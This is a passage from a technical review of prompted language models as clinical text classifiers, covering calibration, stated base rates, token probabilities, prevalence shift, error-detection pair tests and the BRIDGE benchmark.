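The recorded decision is an imperfect standard because it can depend on free beds or a patient's wishes. But the doctor was judged by the same standard and did far better on admission. *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* (2025) shows a milder lean towards admission. Its basic language model ranked 250 patients fairly well (AUROC 0.79), so a higher threshold might remove much of the lean.

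### Examples and base rates in the prompt

Adding examples to the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), which used tables of patient data instead of notes, reports that a model given only instructions correctly identified no cases, with an accuracy of 0.49 and an F1 of zero. With a few examples, accuracy rose to 0.68 and F1 to 0.60.

The class mix of the examples probably matters too. At 2% prevalence, five randomly drawn notes contain no case 90% of the time, while a balanced set of examples suggests that half of all notes are cases. The gain in F1 could come from this effect, from the benefit of seeing the task done, or from both. A developer can measure the effect of the class mix without labels by running the model on the same notes with different mixes of examples and comparing the average predictions.

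Another option is to state the prevalence in the prompt. The figure should come from past records, since taking it from the test set would leak information. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes a prompt with base rates drawn only from training data. A model may not combine the stated rate with the evidence in a note as Bayes' rule requires, but instructions can change its probabilities. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) found that telling a model to consider which measurements were missing changed its risk estimates.

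Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities directly. In the diabetes study, it cut the ECE from 0.222 to 0.064 and the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.151. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.209, which is better than that of the raw probabilities.

Each change to the prompt changes the model's implicit prior, so the developer has to estimate it again. If the prompt already states a 2% prevalence, a later correction to 2% may count the same information twice.

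### Reading out a probability

If the model outputs only a label, the clinic has no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the clinic can prompt the model to output its confidence or read the probabilities it assigns to the next word, or token, just before it answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.06, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives "yes" a score of 0.90.

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, compared several methods for selecting research articles for reviews of 15 drug topics, where relevant articles are rare. They recommend using token probabilities. Large language models averaged an AUPRC above 0.4 with instructions alone and nearly 0.5 with examples, compared with 0.5 for fine-tuned models and 0.55 for a tuned random forest, a much simpler method. Research articles are tidier than clinical notes, so the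 ranking of methods may apply to clinical notes better than the scores do.

Hosted services can add their own errors. Jev, a commercial model in the typed-decision study, returns probabilities rounded to two decimal places. It gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test texts, depending on the dataset, and rescaling can't correct those zeros. Rounding also matters near the top of the scale. If a model has a 50% prior and the clinic's prevalence is 2%, correcting for the difference turns a raw 0.98 into 50% and a raw 0.99 into 67%. When the researchers sent Jev the same texts again, it chose the same label at least 96% of the time, but its probabilities differed by as much as 0.29.

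### Typed decision models under simulated shift

A typed decision model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without generating text. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* compared three of them, including Jev, with classifiers trained on the task. Two of its five datasets contain requests to digital assistants, and the others cover financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question, so none of them is clinical.

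The researchers drew random class mixes centred on the training mix and resampled the test texts to match each one. This design kept the texts within each class the same. On 50 mixes fixed in advance, financial sentiment was the only dataset where Jev's expected calibration error rose significantly more than that of DeBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier. The gap was 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, it fell to 0.4 points, and the largest gap on any dataset was one point.

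Jev's existing errors were much larger, with an ECE of 28 points on hate speech before any shift. Correcting with EM and the implicit prior, which needs no labels, lowered the shifted ECE by 2.7 points for financial sentiment and 1.8 points for hate speech. Recalibrating on labelled texts before EM lowered the hate-speech ECE from 27.1 to 7.1, compared with 25.4 without recalibration. Starting EM from the true class shares instead of the implicit prior raised the ECE for financial sentiment from 10.7 to 17.2.

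The study also measured how many labelled texts DeBERTa needed before its macro-F1 was clearly higher than Jev's:

| Task | Classes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 |
| Question type | 6 | 1,000–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 2,500–5,000 |
| General assistant requests | 150 | More than the 14,939 available |

Fine-tuning a small language model needed fewer labels, at most 2,500 per task, though its lead on the 150-class task was small. A clinic with a few hundred labelled notes and only a few classes might therefore do better by training its own classifier, especially where the prompted model is weak.

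The reassuring result on calibration is less transferable because most of the simulated shifts were moderate, while a move from a balanced benchmark to 1% prevalence is extreme. Under a stronger simulated shift, Jev's ECE on hate speech rose by 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.7. Individual class mixes can also be much worse than the average. One raised the error rate among Jev's accepted hate-speech labels by 22 points.

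### The same prompt at 50% and at 1%

In a direct clinical test, Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o to find confusions of left and right in X-ray reports. They gave it instructions and four worked examples, then tested it on a balanced set with manufactured errors and on real reports. The counts below are calculated from the published recall and precision, and the forecasts assume the balanced set's error rates hold at the real prevalence.

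| Reports | With errors | Found | False alarms | Precision, forecast | Precision, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, manufactured errors | 889 of 1,778 | 847 | 18 | – | 98% |
| Real, two branches | 102 of 7,307 | 91 | 124 | 40% | 42% |
| Real, third branch | 18 of 1,804 | 16 | 57 | 32% | 22% |

The forecast was almost exact at the first two branches, which also supplied the correct reports used to build the balanced set and the material for writing the prompt. At the third branch, the false-positive rate was 3.2%, compared with 2.0% on the balanced set. Nearly half of the 59 wrong answers there came from valid reporting styles that the model misclassified as errors, such as describing both sides together.

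Weng and colleagues also fitted a regression to the flagged reports and estimated that the odds of a flag being false were 240 times higher at the third branch than on the balanced set. The difference in class mix alone multiplies those odds by about 99, so the figure greatly overstates how much worse the model classified the reports.

GPT-4o was more useful when it only extracted body parts and sides, and hand-written rules checked them for conflicts. The system still found 16 of the 18 errors at the third branch, but false alarms fell from 57 to seven.

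### Later models on uneven clinical data

More recent models still have trouble with uncommon classes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* tested Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 234 cases in which a medical board had advised on guardianship. The best accuracy was 86.3%. All three identified at least 93% of cases under the most common legal ground, which made up about two thirds of the total based on the published rates. They identified only about 30% of cases under a rarer ground and often assigned the rest to the common one. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* also reports weaker results in rare categories, for GPT-4 and two other models on Chinese psychiatric records.

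Some apparent false alarms may be findings that the annotators missed. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 labelled 100 neurology notes, missing 22 findings and adding 83 that the reference labels lacked. A second review, limited to the disagreements, found 45 of the 83 additions likely to be valid, so the measured precision was probably too low.

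### Telling a faulty note from its corrected copy

A prompted model can also fail in a way that changing the prevalence would not fix. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, which contains a medical error in one note and is correct in the other. They gave the models each note separately and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the note with the error and cleared the other.

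Flipping a coin for each note would classify both notes in a pair correctly 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than this on average across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, although F1 scores reached 0.80. The best model, Qwen 3-32B, got 28% of pairs right. Gemma 3-4B got 4.6% because it flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the correct ones. On the main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

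Some of these models are better than their below-chance scores suggest. The share of pairs a model gets right, minus the share it gets backwards, equals its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. For Qwen 3-32B that difference is about 21 points, so it got roughly 28% of pairs right and 7% backwards, and gave both notes the same label in the other 65%. Labeling each note at random would get 25% of pairs backwards. When Qwen gave the two notes different labels, it was right about four times in five. Gemma 3-4B got nearly as many pairs backwards as right, so it could hardly tell the notes apart.

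Neither result would be usable on a ward. Qwen 3-32B flagged 49% of correct notes. In 10,000 notes, 100 of them with errors, it would find 69 of the errors and raise about 4,800 false alarms. On the main English set, when a model flagged both a faulty note and its corrected version, it had located the actual error in the faulty note 70% of the time on average, but it then judged the corrected sentence to be wrong too.

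The tendency to over-flag or under-flag also varied between test sets. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Language may not be the whole cause, since 64% of the Japanese notes contained errors, compared with half of the Chinese ones. The untrained models that Ali and colleagues ran on orthopaedic notes also did worse in Punjabi than in English. Instructing the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous turned seven of them from over-flagging to under-flagging on at least one test set. At least 13 models stayed below 25% with either wording.

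GPT-5 mini, a more recent commercial model, got 42% of the pairs right on the main English set, compared with 24% for the best open model. GPT-5 mini's F1 was 0.66, about what a model would score by flagging every note.

### Exam scores and clinical text

Scores also drop sharply on BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical-text tasks in nine languages, for reasons that have little to do with prevalence. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reported that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams and 44.8% on BRIDGE. The BRIDGE score is an average of each task's own measure, so the article's conclusion that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks does not follow from it.

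An earlier version of *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had 87 tasks and 52 models. Given instructions alone, the best model for each type of task scored 69.5 on text classification, 18.4 on answering questions and 9.9 on assigning standard medical codes. Averaging such different tasks gives a low overall score even if the class proportions in every task stay fixed. Exam questions also offer a few answers to choose from, while many BRIDGE tasks require a model to extract information from messy records, code them or summarise them.

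Giving the models five randomly chosen examples raised the overall BRIDGE score of 51 of the 52, in one case from 43.8 to 55.5. Tasks such as extracting names and events gained substantially, which suggests that some errors made without examples came from missing information about the annotators' format or definitions. A hospital choosing a note classifier would learn more from BRIDGE's classification results than from the overall score.
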